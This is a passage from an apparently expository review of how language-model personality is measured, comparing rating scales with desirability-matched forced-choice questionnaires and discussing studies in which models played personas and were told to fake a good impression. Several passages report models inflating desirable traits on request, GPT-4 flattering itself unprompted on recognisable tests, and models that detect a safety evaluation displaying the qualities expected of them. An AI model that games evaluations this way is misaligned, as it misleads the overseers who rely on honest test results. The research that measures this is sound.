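The simulated statements reflected their traits more strongly than real ones usually do. When 438 British volunteers answered 20 mixed triplets of IPIP statements, the reliability of the scores was 0.60 to 0.77, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for ratings of the same statements. In the 16-trait questionnaire, where every statement was forward-keyed, IRT scoring restored much of the variation in people's average scores across traits, which ranged from −1.22 to 1.03. It also changed how people ranked on single traits,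 with a median correlation of 0.88 between IRT scores and simple counts from the same answers. IRT scores agreed only marginally better with rating-scale scores, with a median correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.68 for simple counts.

In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) are more pessimistic about questionnaires whose statements are all keyed in the same direction. In their simulations, Thurstonian IRT scores stayed partly ipsative even with as many as 30 traits, and reliability was insufficient in most conditions that resembled practical use. Correcting ipsative scores therefore requires both IRT and a questionnaire design that provides information about absolute trait levels.

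### Mixed keying against desirability matching

The pair that separated P from Q has a serious flaw, because one statement sounds much better than the other. "Make plans and stick to them" has a desirability of 8.75 and "Do not like poetry" one of 4.63, so a respondent trying to impress would choose the first whether or not it described them better. Statements that claim more of a good trait generally sound better than statements that claim less of it, so pairing the two kinds gives information about trait level but also makes the flattering answer obvious. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-keying or desirability-matching in the construction of forced-choice measures?*, call this a tension that developers must address if forced-choice measures are to be useful in practice.

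In the questionnaire of Okada and colleagues, 12 of the 30 pairs mix forward and reverse keying, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits whose high end is undesirable. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" count as mixed only because calmness is reverse-keyed for neuroticism. If the trait were called emotional stability, as in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, both statements would be forward-keyed, and none of the 30 pairs would be mixed. Renaming a trait doesn't change what a pair measures, so every pair measures a difference between two desirable traits.

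Rearranging these 60 statements would not produce mixed pairs that are closely matched on desirability. The least desirable statement about the good end of a trait, "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy", is rated 6.45, while the most desirable statement about the bad end, "Don't talk a lot", is rated 4.98. Any pair combining the two ends would therefore have a mismatch of at least 1.47, about eight times the largest one in the questionnaire. A developer would need new statements of roughly neutral desirability at both ends, such as mild forms of bluntness or sociability.

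The simulation figures above are also too optimistic for a matched questionnaire. The five simulated traits had the correlations of the Big Five without neuroticism reversed, so the forward-keyed design included pairs such as "Get stressed out easily" and "Make friends easily", which matching would exclude. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that reversing neuroticism into emotional stability would make the average correlation between traits positive and significantly worsen the recovery of the true trait levels.

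Suppose two good-sounding statements have strengths of 0.8 (left) and 1.0 (right). If a respondent's level rises by one standard deviation on the right-hand trait alone, the formula gives a rise in s of 1.0/√2, or 0.71. If the respondent improves by one standard deviation on all five traits, s rises by only (1.0 − 0.8)/√2, or 0.14, and with equal strengths it would not change at all. A matched questionnaire therefore hardly registers a shift towards the good end on every trait, whether the model is exaggerating all its virtues equally or really is kinder, calmer and more diligent than the others.

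Some information about trait level remains because statements differ in strength. The rest of the estimate depends on the scoring model's starting assumption about how trait levels are distributed. Okada and colleagues assumed that the five traits are independent, but drew their personas from a distribution in which desirable traits tend to occur together. In that distribution, the average of a persona's five traits (with emotional stability in place of neuroticism) has more than twice the variance it would have if the traits were independent. Personas with desirable levels of all five traits, or undesirable levels of all five, will therefore tend to receive scores too close to the middle.

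### One model is one respondent

Thurstonian IRT estimates a statement's strength from how answers change as respondents' trait levels change. For the 30 graded pairs, it must estimate 60 strengths and 180 thresholds. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used 1,000 simulated respondents for a questionnaire of the same length, and several hundred real people for their other questionnaires.

A language model without a persona counts as one respondent even if it completes the questionnaire 1,000 times, because its trait levels (θ) are presumably the same every time. If θ never varies, neither does a × θ, where a is how strongly a statement reflects the trait. The software then cannot distinguish a statement with a large a from one with a small a and a different threshold.

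Researchers generate the respondents they need to fit an item response theory (IRT) model. Okada and colleagues described each of their 50 personas with a sentence of adjectives for every trait. Nine language models answered as each persona under two instructions, which gave 900 completed questionnaires. The researchers fitted one IRT model to all of them, so the scores are on the same scale and can be compared directly across language models and instructions.

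The pooled analysis treats the 900 questionnaires as separate respondents, though 18 of them come from each persona, and the researchers suggest that future work should model this dependence. The analysis also assumes that a statement has the same strength for a small Gemini model as for Claude Opus 4.5, and the same strength when a model tries to impress as when it answers honestly. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the mean of this group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A score of +1 on agreeableness therefore compares a respondent with the other personas, half of whose answers come from the prompt to make a good impression. It does not measure how agreeable the respondent is compared with people.

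A less common option would be to estimate the strengths and thresholds from people and then apply them to a single language model. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had too few call-centre workers to analyse separately, so they scored them with the values from the larger sample of 610 people. A language model could be scored the same way, without any persona, and its score would be on a human scale. This assumes that the statements work for the model as they do for people, which is doubtful for "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". Okada and colleagues recommend giving the same matched questionnaire to people and language models and scoring both with the same IRT model. The people's answers would also provide the strengths and thresholds needed to score a single language model.

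## The same models on a rating scale and on forced choice

Thurstonian IRT needs many respondents, so it is little use for comparing six chatbots in their default character, but counting choices still works. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, counted ranks in a forced-choice questionnaire and compared the results with the same six models' ratings of the same statements. They present this as the first forced-choice personality test for language models. They conclude that the format captures differences between models better than ratings do, gives more consistent answers and depends less on temperature, but their data only partly support these conclusions.

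### Two questionnaires from 120 statements

The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The statements came from the IPIP-NEO-120, which has 24 for each Big Five trait, with four for each of the trait's six facets (narrower parts of a trait, such as anger and anxiety within neuroticism).

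In the rating version, Li and colleagues gave a model one statement at a time and asked how similar the statement was to its "nature as an AI language model". The scale ran from 1 ("Not at all similar") to 7 ("Completely aligned"), with a midpoint labelled "Neutral or not relevant". They set the temperature to zero, asked for each rating ten times and averaged the answers.

In the forced-choice version, a model ranked three statements, each about a different trait, from most to least similar to itself. The researchers sorted the 120 statements into 40 such blocks in five different ways. They showed every block in all six possible orders, so each model answered 1,200 forced-choice prompts, the same number as for the ratings.

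The same six models rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 10, and the researchers took the median. Statements in a block could differ by up to two points, or 22% of the scale's range, whereas the worst-matched pair in the questionnaire by Okada and colleagues differs by about 2% of its scale's range. Going by the ratings in that later questionnaire, the two-point rule would allow "Complete tasks successfully" (9.00 out of 9) to share a block with "Can say things beautifully" (7.62). A model that ranked statements only by desirability would always put the diligent one first.

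### Which traits came out high

Both formats put conscientiousness and agreeableness high, openness in the middle, and neuroticism and extraversion low. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost level on the rating scale, but conscientiousness was clearly ahead for most models in forced choice. Extraversion was low to moderate on the rating scale and much lower in forced choice. Li and colleagues chart the two sets of scores in different units, so readers can compare the order and rough spacing of the traits but not the exact distances.

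The gap between conscientiousness and agreeableness may be smaller than the rankings suggest. If a model favors a conscientiousness statement only slightly over an agreeableness statement, it may well rate both 6 on the rating scale. A ranking has to place one above the other, and a model that answers consistently will put the same one on top in all six orders. A slight but steady preference then separates the two by a full rank, just as a strong one would. The rankings are therefore good evidence that most of the models lean towards conscientiousness, but poor evidence of how strongly.

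For extraversion, Li and colleagues argue that the lower score is more accurate, because language models have no social needs and may rate themselves as more outgoing due to social expectations in their training text. No independent measure of the models' extraversion supports this, and the difference could come from the design of the two formats. A model that considers the extraversion items irrelevant to an AI can answer 4, "Neutral or not relevant", to all of them and score exactly in the middle of the rating scale. The ranking has no such option. If the model ranks the irrelevant statement last each time, it loses a point on each of the 18 forward-keyed extraversion items and gains one on each of the six reverse-keyed items. It then scores −12 on a scale from −24 to +24, which is strongly introverted, even though its judgment of the items hasn't changed.

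Directional bias could also contribute. Because 18 of the 24 items are forward-keyed, a model that adds one point to every answer gets an extraversion rating half a point too high. Loose desirability matching could have lowered the forced-choice score further if extraversion statements sound slightly less admirable than the statements beside them.

### What the points add up to

A forward-keyed statement added +1 to its trait's score if ranked first, 0 if second and −1 if third. Reverse-keyed statements were scored the opposite way. The points in a block always add up to zero if all three statements have the same keying, but may not if the keying is mixed.

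| Position of the one reverse-keyed statement | Its points | Points of the two forward-keyed statements | Block total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0 and −1 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| Third | +1 | +1 and 0 | +2 |

With two reverse-keyed statements and one forward-keyed statement, the possible totals are again −2, 0 and +2. The scores are therefore only partly ipsative, because a model's total over all traits can vary only through the mixed blocks. Li and colleagues do not state how many of their blocks are mixed. Some of those, like the neuroticism pairs of Okada and colleagues, will be mixed only because the trait is scored as neuroticism, and would always add up to zero if it were scored as emotional stability.

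Li and colleagues illustrate the claim that forced choice captures differences between models better with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose ratings differed markedly from those of the other models while its forced-choice scores resembled theirs. They suggest that the rating prompt introduced measurement error. But the example is an odd one for this claim, because forced choice made the model look more like the others. Ipsative scoring would also produce this result if GPT-3.5-turbo differed from the others mainly in its overall level, since ranks discard most of that information.

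The rankings separate the traits and facets within a single model. This is useful for describing that model's profile, but less useful for deciding which of two models is more agreeable.

### Two consistency indices

The study's consistency indices range from 0.784 to 0.928 for forced choice and from 0.333 to 0.853 for ratings, but the two indices have little in common besides their name.

The rating index compares forward- and reverse-keyed items. For each trait, let F be the average of the forward-keyed items and R the average of the reverse-keyed items after reverse scoring. The index is the average over the five traits of

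1 − |F − R| / 7

F − R is the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues computed, so the index largely measures directional bias. The largest possible gap on a seven-point scale is 6, not 7, so the index cannot fall below 1/7, or about 0.14.

The forced-choice index measures how consistently a model ranks statements when their order changes. A block contains three pairs of statements, and the model ranks each pair six times, once for each presentation order. For each pair, the researchers count how often the more common ranking occurred and divide by six. The more common of two rankings must occur at least three times, so the index cannot fall below 0.5. A model that ranks at random averages 3.94 out of 6, or 0.66.

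Some imaginary respondents show how differently the two behave.

| Respondent | Rating index | Forced-choice index |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 7 to everything | 0.14 | – |
| Answers 4 to everything | 1.00 | – |
| Ranks statements by their position in the prompt | – | 0.50 |
| Answers at random | about 0.97 | about 0.66 |
| Always gives the most flattering answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random answers score well on the rating index because the averages for both kinds of item fall near the midpoint. A model that always gives the most socially desirable answer scores perfectly on both indices, so neither index can show whether a format reduces socially desirable answering. Showing that requires comparing answers under honest and fake-good instructions, as Okada and colleagues did.

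The next table gives the published indices. The third column converts the rating index back into the average gap between F and R in scale points. The last column rescales the forced-choice index so that 0 means random ranking and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Rating index | Gap between F and R | Forced-choice index | Rescaled forced-choice index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.333 | 4.7 | 0.824 | 0.49 |
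| GLM-4-9B | 0.853 | 1.0 | 0.784 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.777 | 1.6 | 0.858 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 1.9 | 0.923 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.668 | 2.3 | 0.901 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.701 | 2.1 | 0.928 | 0.79 |

The rating and forced-choice indices measure different things, and they have different minimums and different values for a respondent who pays no attention, so GPT-4o's 0.923 against 0.733 doesn't mean that it answered forced-choice questions more reliably. GLM-4-9B had the best rating index and the worst forced-choice index. It may have had little directional bias, or it may have stayed near the middle of the scale and ranked rather haphazardly.

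On forced choice, the three strongest models mostly kept the same ranking when the statements changed places, while the small models were much less consistent. Each block appeared in all six orders, so a model that ranked purely by position would score exactly zero on every trait instead of getting a profile that looks like a personality.

The gaps in the third column are large, even for models that were good at the time. Part of the cause may be that keying differs by facet. All four self-efficacy items are forward-keyed and all four cautiousness items are reverse-keyed, although both facets belong to conscientiousness. A model that rates itself as very capable but only moderately cautious would therefore show a gap without any bias. The prompt may also have widened the gaps by asking about the model's nature as an AI, since a model could reasonably deny both that it loves large parties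 and that it avoids crowds. Li and colleagues also observed that statements like "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training and produce very low ratings.

In the rankings, they repeated the prompt in such cases until they got a valid answer, and they also rejected answers that ranked all three statements equally. They acknowledge that repeating the prompt may affect the authenticity of the results. A tie may be the most accurate answer an AI can give to three statements about parties, tidiness and daydreaming.

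A fair comparison would apply the same tests to both formats. To check the effect of presentation, the researchers could have reversed the rating scale in some prompts and measured how often a model's judgment of a statement changed. To check the effect of keying, they could have calculated forced-choice scores separately for forward- and reverse-keyed statements.

### The claim about temperature

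Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less affected by temperature. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for all six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed. At temperatures above 0.7, the two small open models became less consistent, and the trait scores of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o shifted noticeably.

The experiment ran the sweep only on the forced-choice questionnaire, so it can show that forced choice is fairly stable for some models, but not that it is more stable than a rating scale. The limited evidence on ratings gives no reason to expect a large difference, because temperature had little effect in the rating experiment of Salecha and colleagues.

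### A check on choices about emotion

Li and colleagues changed the format of the personality questions, whereas *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* kept the personality scores fixed and changed the format used to measure the behaviour they were meant to predict. GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. The character could put on an emotion it did not feel (surface acting), change the feeling itself (deep acting) or show what it felt (genuine expression). The Big Five scores came from members of the public, who had rated the characters on pairs of adjectives.

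The table shows the rank correlations between the characters' traits and the strategies, both when the model chose one strategy per situation and when it rated how likely it was to use each.

| Trait | Answer format | Surface acting | Deep acting | Genuine expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | choice | −0.446 | +0.597 | −0.570 |
| Conscientiousness | rating | −0.280 | +0.626 | −0.516 |
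| Emotional stability | choice | −0.350 | +0.522 | −0.517 |
| Emotional stability | rating | −0.368 | +0.503 | −0.495 |
| Agreeableness | choice | −0.276 | +0.144 | −0.072 |
| Agreeableness | rating | +0.123 | +0.244 | +0.186 |

Conscientiousness correlated negatively with genuine expression in both formats (−0.570 and −0.516). In forced choice, the shares of the three strategies always add up to 100%, so a character who chooses deep acting more often has to choose something else less often, and a negative correlation somewhere is almost unavoidable. Ratings have no fixed total, so that constraint can't explain the negative correlation there.

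Agreeableness shows the opposite case. Agreeable characters rated all three strategies slightly higher, a pattern that forced choices could hardly express. However, none of those correlations was significant, so this only illustrates the constraint.

The check used one model and one set of 50 characters, which the researchers had picked to be as different from one another as possible. Strong contrasts like these make a correlation easier to find in any format. The two formats also agreed on a result that differs from human findings. Earlier studies of people linked higher conscientiousness to more genuine expression, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite on both the rating scale and forced choice.

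### Ratings and choices in tests of values

A more direct test of the two formats is whether a model's ratings predict its choices between the same options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,144 situations, mostly moral and practical dilemmas. A model rated each possible response alone, using one of six phrases, and later chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. Of 35 configurations of open models, 17 gave enough usable answers for the comparison. In the median configuration, the response with the higher rating won about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 met all the study's criteria for a dependable effect, and all ten were instruction-tuned.

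Ratings and choices are clearly related, but 73% agreement is only about halfway between chance (50%) and 100%. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. Option order also changed the choices in each of the 18 configurations with enough data, by up to 16 percentage points.

The researchers then had a scoring model infer which of ten basic human values, such as security and achievement, each answer expressed. The rankings of the values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and forced choices, but only at 0.43 and 0.50 between each of these and free-text answers. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because the scoring model detected too little value content in many of the answers.

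The same analysis would work on Li and colleagues' data. Each of their models has an average rating for each of the 120 statements and a ranking for each of 200 blocks, which gives 600 pairs for checking whether the higher-rated statement also ranked higher. This would show how much the two formats disagree about individual statements, which can't be seen in the trait scores.

Letting models decline a comparison can also strengthen or weaken the match between their stated values and their decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models prefer in the abstract with the values behind their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions also offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the models chose these options in at least 48% of cases. With those answers excluded, the value rankings matched the decisions much better, and the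 correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered the two options as well, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models, since few clear decisions remained.

This suggests that ranking personality blocks without ties mixes firm preferences with arbitrary ones. Graded forced choice records the difference through its "About the same" option, but a model that chose this option constantly would leave little to score.

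### Does the format change which model comes out on top?

Researchers who measure cultural values disagree about the direction of format effects. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites several conflicting findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported near-random survey answers, Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment without closed options, and Moore and colleagues found answers relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. These studies compare a closed list with free text, so they bear only indirectly on how ratings compare with rankings. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether measured cultural alignment comes from the model or from the design of the evaluation. They conclude that survey-based methods have significant limitations and that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture.

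Within a single format, comparisons between models can be fairly stable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options, and varied the topic, the model's role, the language and the temperature. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models kept much the same order.

The ranking of models can change with the answer format. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same questions in multiple-choice, agreement-rating and open-ended formats. Mistral-7B was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, where it often avoided committing to an answer. Its answers to questions from US opinion surveys were closest to the public's in multiple choice and furthest in the agreement ratings.

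The rating scale also hid some of the bias. When a question gave too little information to answer it, the models rarely chose the midpoint. They agreed strongly with some stereotypes and rejected others just as strongly, so the average was close to zero.

Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that changing the format may also change the task. They had models rate their agreement with each statement separately, so a model could endorse two mutually exclusive answers, which multiple choice does not permit. The same applies to personality, where "How well does this describe you?" and "Which of these describes you best?" are different questions. A model may answer both accurately and still get two different profiles.

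## Whether forced choice resists socially desirable answering, in people and in models

Psychologists have used forced choice since the 1940s, largely because some respondents have a reason to exaggerate. On a rating scale, a job applicant can claim to be diligent, calm and friendly all at once. Psychologists call this faking and study it in two ways. In a directed-faking experiment, volunteers answer a questionnaire honestly and then again with instructions to make a good impression, or separate groups do one or the other. In a field comparison, researchers compare the scores of real applicants with those of people who have nothing to gain.

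Researchers usually measure faking with Cohen's d, the difference between the average faked and honest scores divided by the standard deviation of scores among people. A d of 0.5 means the average faker scores higher than about 69% of honest respondents. On rating scales, Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) found shifts ranging from 0.47 for agreeableness to 0.93 for emotional stability when the same people answered honestly and then faked. Real job applicants exaggerate less. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) found that they scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on extraversion and nearly 0.5 higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability.

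### How much forced choice helps people

Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, pooled studies comparing forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high, which would mean almost complete protection against faking.

That figure probably overstates how well forced choice resists faking. More than 120,000 of the people in the analysis came from a single study of a personality test for US Army recruits. Trent and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the supposedly honest group in that study took the test alongside real selection tests and wasn't told it was only for research. That group may also have been trying to impress, and if so, a difference near zero shows little about the format.

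*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison by including only studies that used matched versions of a questionnaire in both formats. The percentiles in the table are converted from its effect sizes.

| | Shift on ratings (d) | Average faker's percentile | Shift on forced choice (d) | Average faker's percentile |
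|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.75 | 77th | 0.41 | 66th |
| Traits the situation favours | 0.99 | 84th | 0.61 | 73rd |

Forced choice only partly reduces faking in people. It removed about 45% of the shift in scores overall, and 38% on the traits that fakers had most reason to exaggerate. An average faker still gains a good deal, most of all on those traits.

Single experiments vary widely around these averages. Christiansen and colleagues (2005) found a shift of 0.26 on forced choice and 0.96 on ratings, Bowen and colleagues (2002) found 0.24 and 0.41, and Heggestad and colleagues (2006) found that people could fake both formats to a similar degree. Among real applicants, forced choice has almost no advantage for conscientiousness, the trait employers value most widely. In pooled field comparisons, applicants scored 0.35 higher than other people on partly ipsative forced-choice questionnaires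 and 0.37 higher on rating scales.

Faking can raise average scores, but an employer mostly cares about the order of applicants, which would stay the same if everybody exaggerated by the same amount. Speer and colleagues found that forced-choice and rating scores for the same traits correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly, and at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version. Faking therefore changes the order of respondents even on forced choice, though it does less damage there than on ratings. The two formats predicted outcomes such as job performance about equally well overall, but forced-choice scores predicted them better when people were faking. In a review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude that faking lowers the validity of personality tests without making them useless.

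### What the protection depends on

Cao and Drasgow found that forced-choice questionnaires resisted faking more consistently when the statements in a block were balanced in social desirability and when the scoring produced normative scores. Li and colleagues, who studied the conflict between desirability matching and mixed keying, therefore claim only that "properly designed" measures resist faking.

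Simply counting choices can make faking look worse than it does on a rating scale. In six small experiments with purely ipsative scores, 366 people in total answered honestly and then faked. Conscientiousness rose by 1.08 standard deviations and extraversion by 0.87, while agreeableness fell by 0.49. Agreeableness probably fell because ipsative scores have a fixed total, so when respondents raise the traits they think an employer wants, their scores on other traits have to go down. In 24 samples with partly ipsative scores, conscientiousness rose by only 0.41.

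How well forced choice resists faking also depends on what the respondent is trying to look good for. Cao and Drasgow found more score inflation on facets relevant to the target job. Two statements can sound equally good in general while one obviously suits a nurse better. In *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, a dissertation that preceded the published meta-analysis, Cao (2016) had 1,559 people answer a vocational interest questionnaire with a particular job in mind. They exaggerated their interest in the field that matched the job. Forced choice reduced exaggeration in the other fields but not in the matching one, and faking still weakened the link between the interest scores and the outcomes they should predict.

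A language model that detects a safety evaluation may readily infer which qualities it should display. Forced-choice statements matched for social desirability among adults in general may then no longer be equally desirable in that setting.

### Nine models told to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues applied the directed-faking experiment to language models in December 2025. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model played the same 50 personas, whose descriptions used words such as "extremely", "very" or "a bit" to show how strong each trait was.

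Every prompt told the model that it was the respondent and should answer as this person would. In the honest condition, the prompt told the model to present itself as it really was, and in the fake-good condition, to answer "to give a really good impression of yourself". Each persona answered the same 60 statements as seven-point ratings and as 30 graded pairs, in both conditions. In total, the nine models gave 54,000 ratings and 27,000 comparisons. The order of the questions varied between personas but stayed the same for each persona in both conditions, so it could not cause a difference between honest and faked answers.

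The pairs were the closely matched ones described earlier, whose statements differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point desirability scale. Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with Thurstonian IRT and the ratings with a related model, in which each answer depends on how well a single statement fits. Within each format, honest and faked scores are on the same scale.

The researchers assigned the profiles, so they could also check whether each format recovered them. This check isn't possible with people, because nobody knows a person's true personality.

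### The effect size

For each persona and trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score. They then divided the average of these shifts by their standard deviation, which gives an effect size called d_z:

d_z = mean of the shifts / standard deviation of the shifts

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a move towards the desirable end. The table shows the calculation for agreeableness with four invented personas.

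| Persona | Honest score | Fake-good score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The mean shift of 0.85 divided by 0.60 gives a d_z of 1.42. If the researchers had divided by the standard deviation of the honest scores instead, as studies of people often do, the same answers would have given an effect size of 1.06. When honest and faked scores are equally spread out and correlate at r, the two measures are related by

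d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

d_z and d are equal when r, the correlation between the paired scores, is 0.5. When r is 0.8, d_z is about 1.6 times as large as d, because the personas all shift by similar amounts. A d_z of 1 for a language model and a d of 1 for people can therefore correspond to different amounts of exaggeration.

Because d_z divides the average shift in scores by the standard deviation of the shifts, it also makes imprecise questionnaires look more resistant to faking. Suppose a fake-good instruction raises scores by 0.5 on average on two questionnaires, but the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the precise one and 0.8 on the imprecise one because of measurement error. Then d_z is 1.25 on the precise questionnaire and 0.63 on the imprecise one, although the model exaggerated by the same amount on both.

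### What happened to the scores

When told to make a good impression on the rating scale, every model shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, becoming more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic, whatever persona it was playing. Okada and colleagues describe these shifts as comparable in size to those of people told to fake, though the comparison is rough because d_z and d are calculated differently.

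The shifts were much smaller on the matched pairs, and often close to zero. The average effect fell for every model, and it fell most for those that had exaggerated most on the rating scale. Most models had an average d_z below 0.5, and some were below 0.2, which the researchers treat as negligible. A few models still shifted noticeably. Larger models sometimes did better than smaller ones from the same company, but not reliably.

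Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a drop. For d_z to fall from 1.0 to 0.2 with the same average shift, the standard deviation of the shifts would have to be five times as large. Okada and colleagues also plotted the average honest and fake-good profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were far apart on ratings and much closer on pairs. This comparison doesn't depend on the standard deviation of the shifts.

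A measured effect near zero doesn't prove complete resistance to socially desirable answering. With 50 personas, the margin of error for a single d_z is about ±0.28, so a measured value of 0.1 could reflect a true value of almost 0.4, well above the researchers' limit of 0.2 for a negligible shift.

The result points in the same direction as the human evidence but seems stronger. Forced choice removed a little under half of the shift in people, but most of it here. One reason may be that the statements here were closely matched for desirability, while the studies that Speer and colleagues pooled did not all control for it. Another may be that every prompt described the persona, so a model that found two statements equally impressive could still use the adjectives in the description to choose between them. A person trying to impress has no such description, and neither does a chatbot answering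 as itself.

### How much of the assigned profile survives

Okada and colleagues measured recovery as the correlation between the assigned trait levels and the levels estimated from the honest answers across the 50 personas. They count 0.70 or more as strong, 0.50 to 0.70 as acceptable and anything lower as insufficient. Ratings often recovered the profiles better than pairs did, but most models still reached at least 0.50 on the pairs. The researchers conclude that matched forced choice reduces socially desirable answering while largely preserving trait information.

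Part of the loss may simply be due to the number of answers. Each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this could put the pairs at a disadvantage. Psychologists can estimate the effect of halving a questionnaire with the Spearman-Brown formula, which turns a reliability of ρ into

0.5ρ / (1 − 0.5ρ)

Halving a rating scale with a reliability of 0.80 would lower its reliability to 0.67, and the highest correlation its scores could have with the true levels would fall from 0.89 to 0.82. This is only a rough guide to forced choice, because comparing statements is not the same as answering half as many ratings. But forced choice also gave considerably less reliable scores in people, when 558 psychology students in Madrid answered 60 statements both as ratings and as 30 pairs.

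A more serious problem is that a recovery of 0.70 does not show that a questionnaire measures how high a persona's traits are. Suppose a questionnaire recorded each persona's relative profile perfectly but nothing about its overall level. Its score for a trait would be the persona's level on that trait minus the persona's average over all five, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. If the traits have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the correlation between this score and the true level is about

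√((1 − ρ) × 4/5)

The traits have an average correlation of 0.31 in the distribution that produced the personas. A questionnaire that could not tell a persona with five excellent traits from one with five poor ones would therefore still reach a recovery of 0.74, within the range that Okada and colleagues call strong.

Such a questionnaire would also seem to resist faking, because its scores would not change if a model exaggerated all its virtues equally. The near-zero shifts and acceptable recovery are therefore what one would expect from a questionnaire that mainly measures how strong a model's traits are relative to each other. The matched pairs retain some information about absolute trait levels, but the published summary figures don't show how much.

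The researchers could settle this by averaging the five estimated traits of each persona, averaging the five assigned traits, and correlating the two averages across personas. A high correlation would mean that the pairs can distinguish generally admirable personas from generally disagreeable ones. A correlation near zero would mean that the format only shows which traits stand out within a persona. The test would need no new answers from the models because Okada and colleagues have released their data and code.

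### An average shift can hide a lost profile

A second test is whether the faked answers still reveal the assigned profile. The main comparison of the two formats uses recovery of that profile under honest instructions, but a user who suspects that a model is faking has only the faked answers.

The average shift in scores cannot show whether forced choice resists socially desirable answering. Suppose a model trying to impress finds the two matched statements in every pair equally good and always answers "About the same". All 50 personas then get practically the same scores, near the middle of the scale. Their honest scores also average near the middle, because the researchers drew the trait levels around a mean of zero. The mean shift and d_z would therefore be close to zero, even though the faked answers would contain no information about the personas.

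The models may not have done this, and the persona descriptions in the prompts make it less likely. The correlation between the assigned levels and the estimates from the faked answers would show whether they did. A format usefully resists faking only if, in the fake-good condition, scores shift little and the correlation is high. In people, Speer and colleagues' figures suggest that the correlation falls, because scores on the pairs or larger blocks agreed less with ratings when people faked their answers.

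### Following an instruction, flattering on a test, and learning to sound good

The experiment shows that matched forced choice makes it harder for a model to follow an instruction to fake. People who give language models personality tests seldom include such an instruction. They usually worry that a model will try to impress them without being told to, either because it recognises the test or because training has made good-sounding answers a habit.

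Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 flattered itself unprompted on a recognisable test, giving more desirable answers as the number of questions grew. Okada and colleagues' honest condition doesn't measure this effect, because its prompt announces a personality questionnaire, as the fake-good prompt does. A model that flatters itself whenever it recognises a questionnaire would do so in both conditions.

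Matching should help with models too, because a model that picks whichever answer sounds better has little to go on when two statements sound equally good. A direct test would give current models the same statements as Likert ratings and as matched pairs, without a persona, and vary whether the prompt mentions a personality test and how many questions it contains. The answers to single pairs could be compared without an IRT model. If mentioning the test shifted the ratings but not the choices, forced choice would have reduced socially desirable answering. If the choices shifted as well, the model would have detected a difference between the statements that the desirability ratings used for matching had missed.

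A habit learned in training is harder to detect. The scores in the two conditions can be written, in simplified form, as

honest score = character + habit

fake-good score = character + habit + deliberate exaggeration

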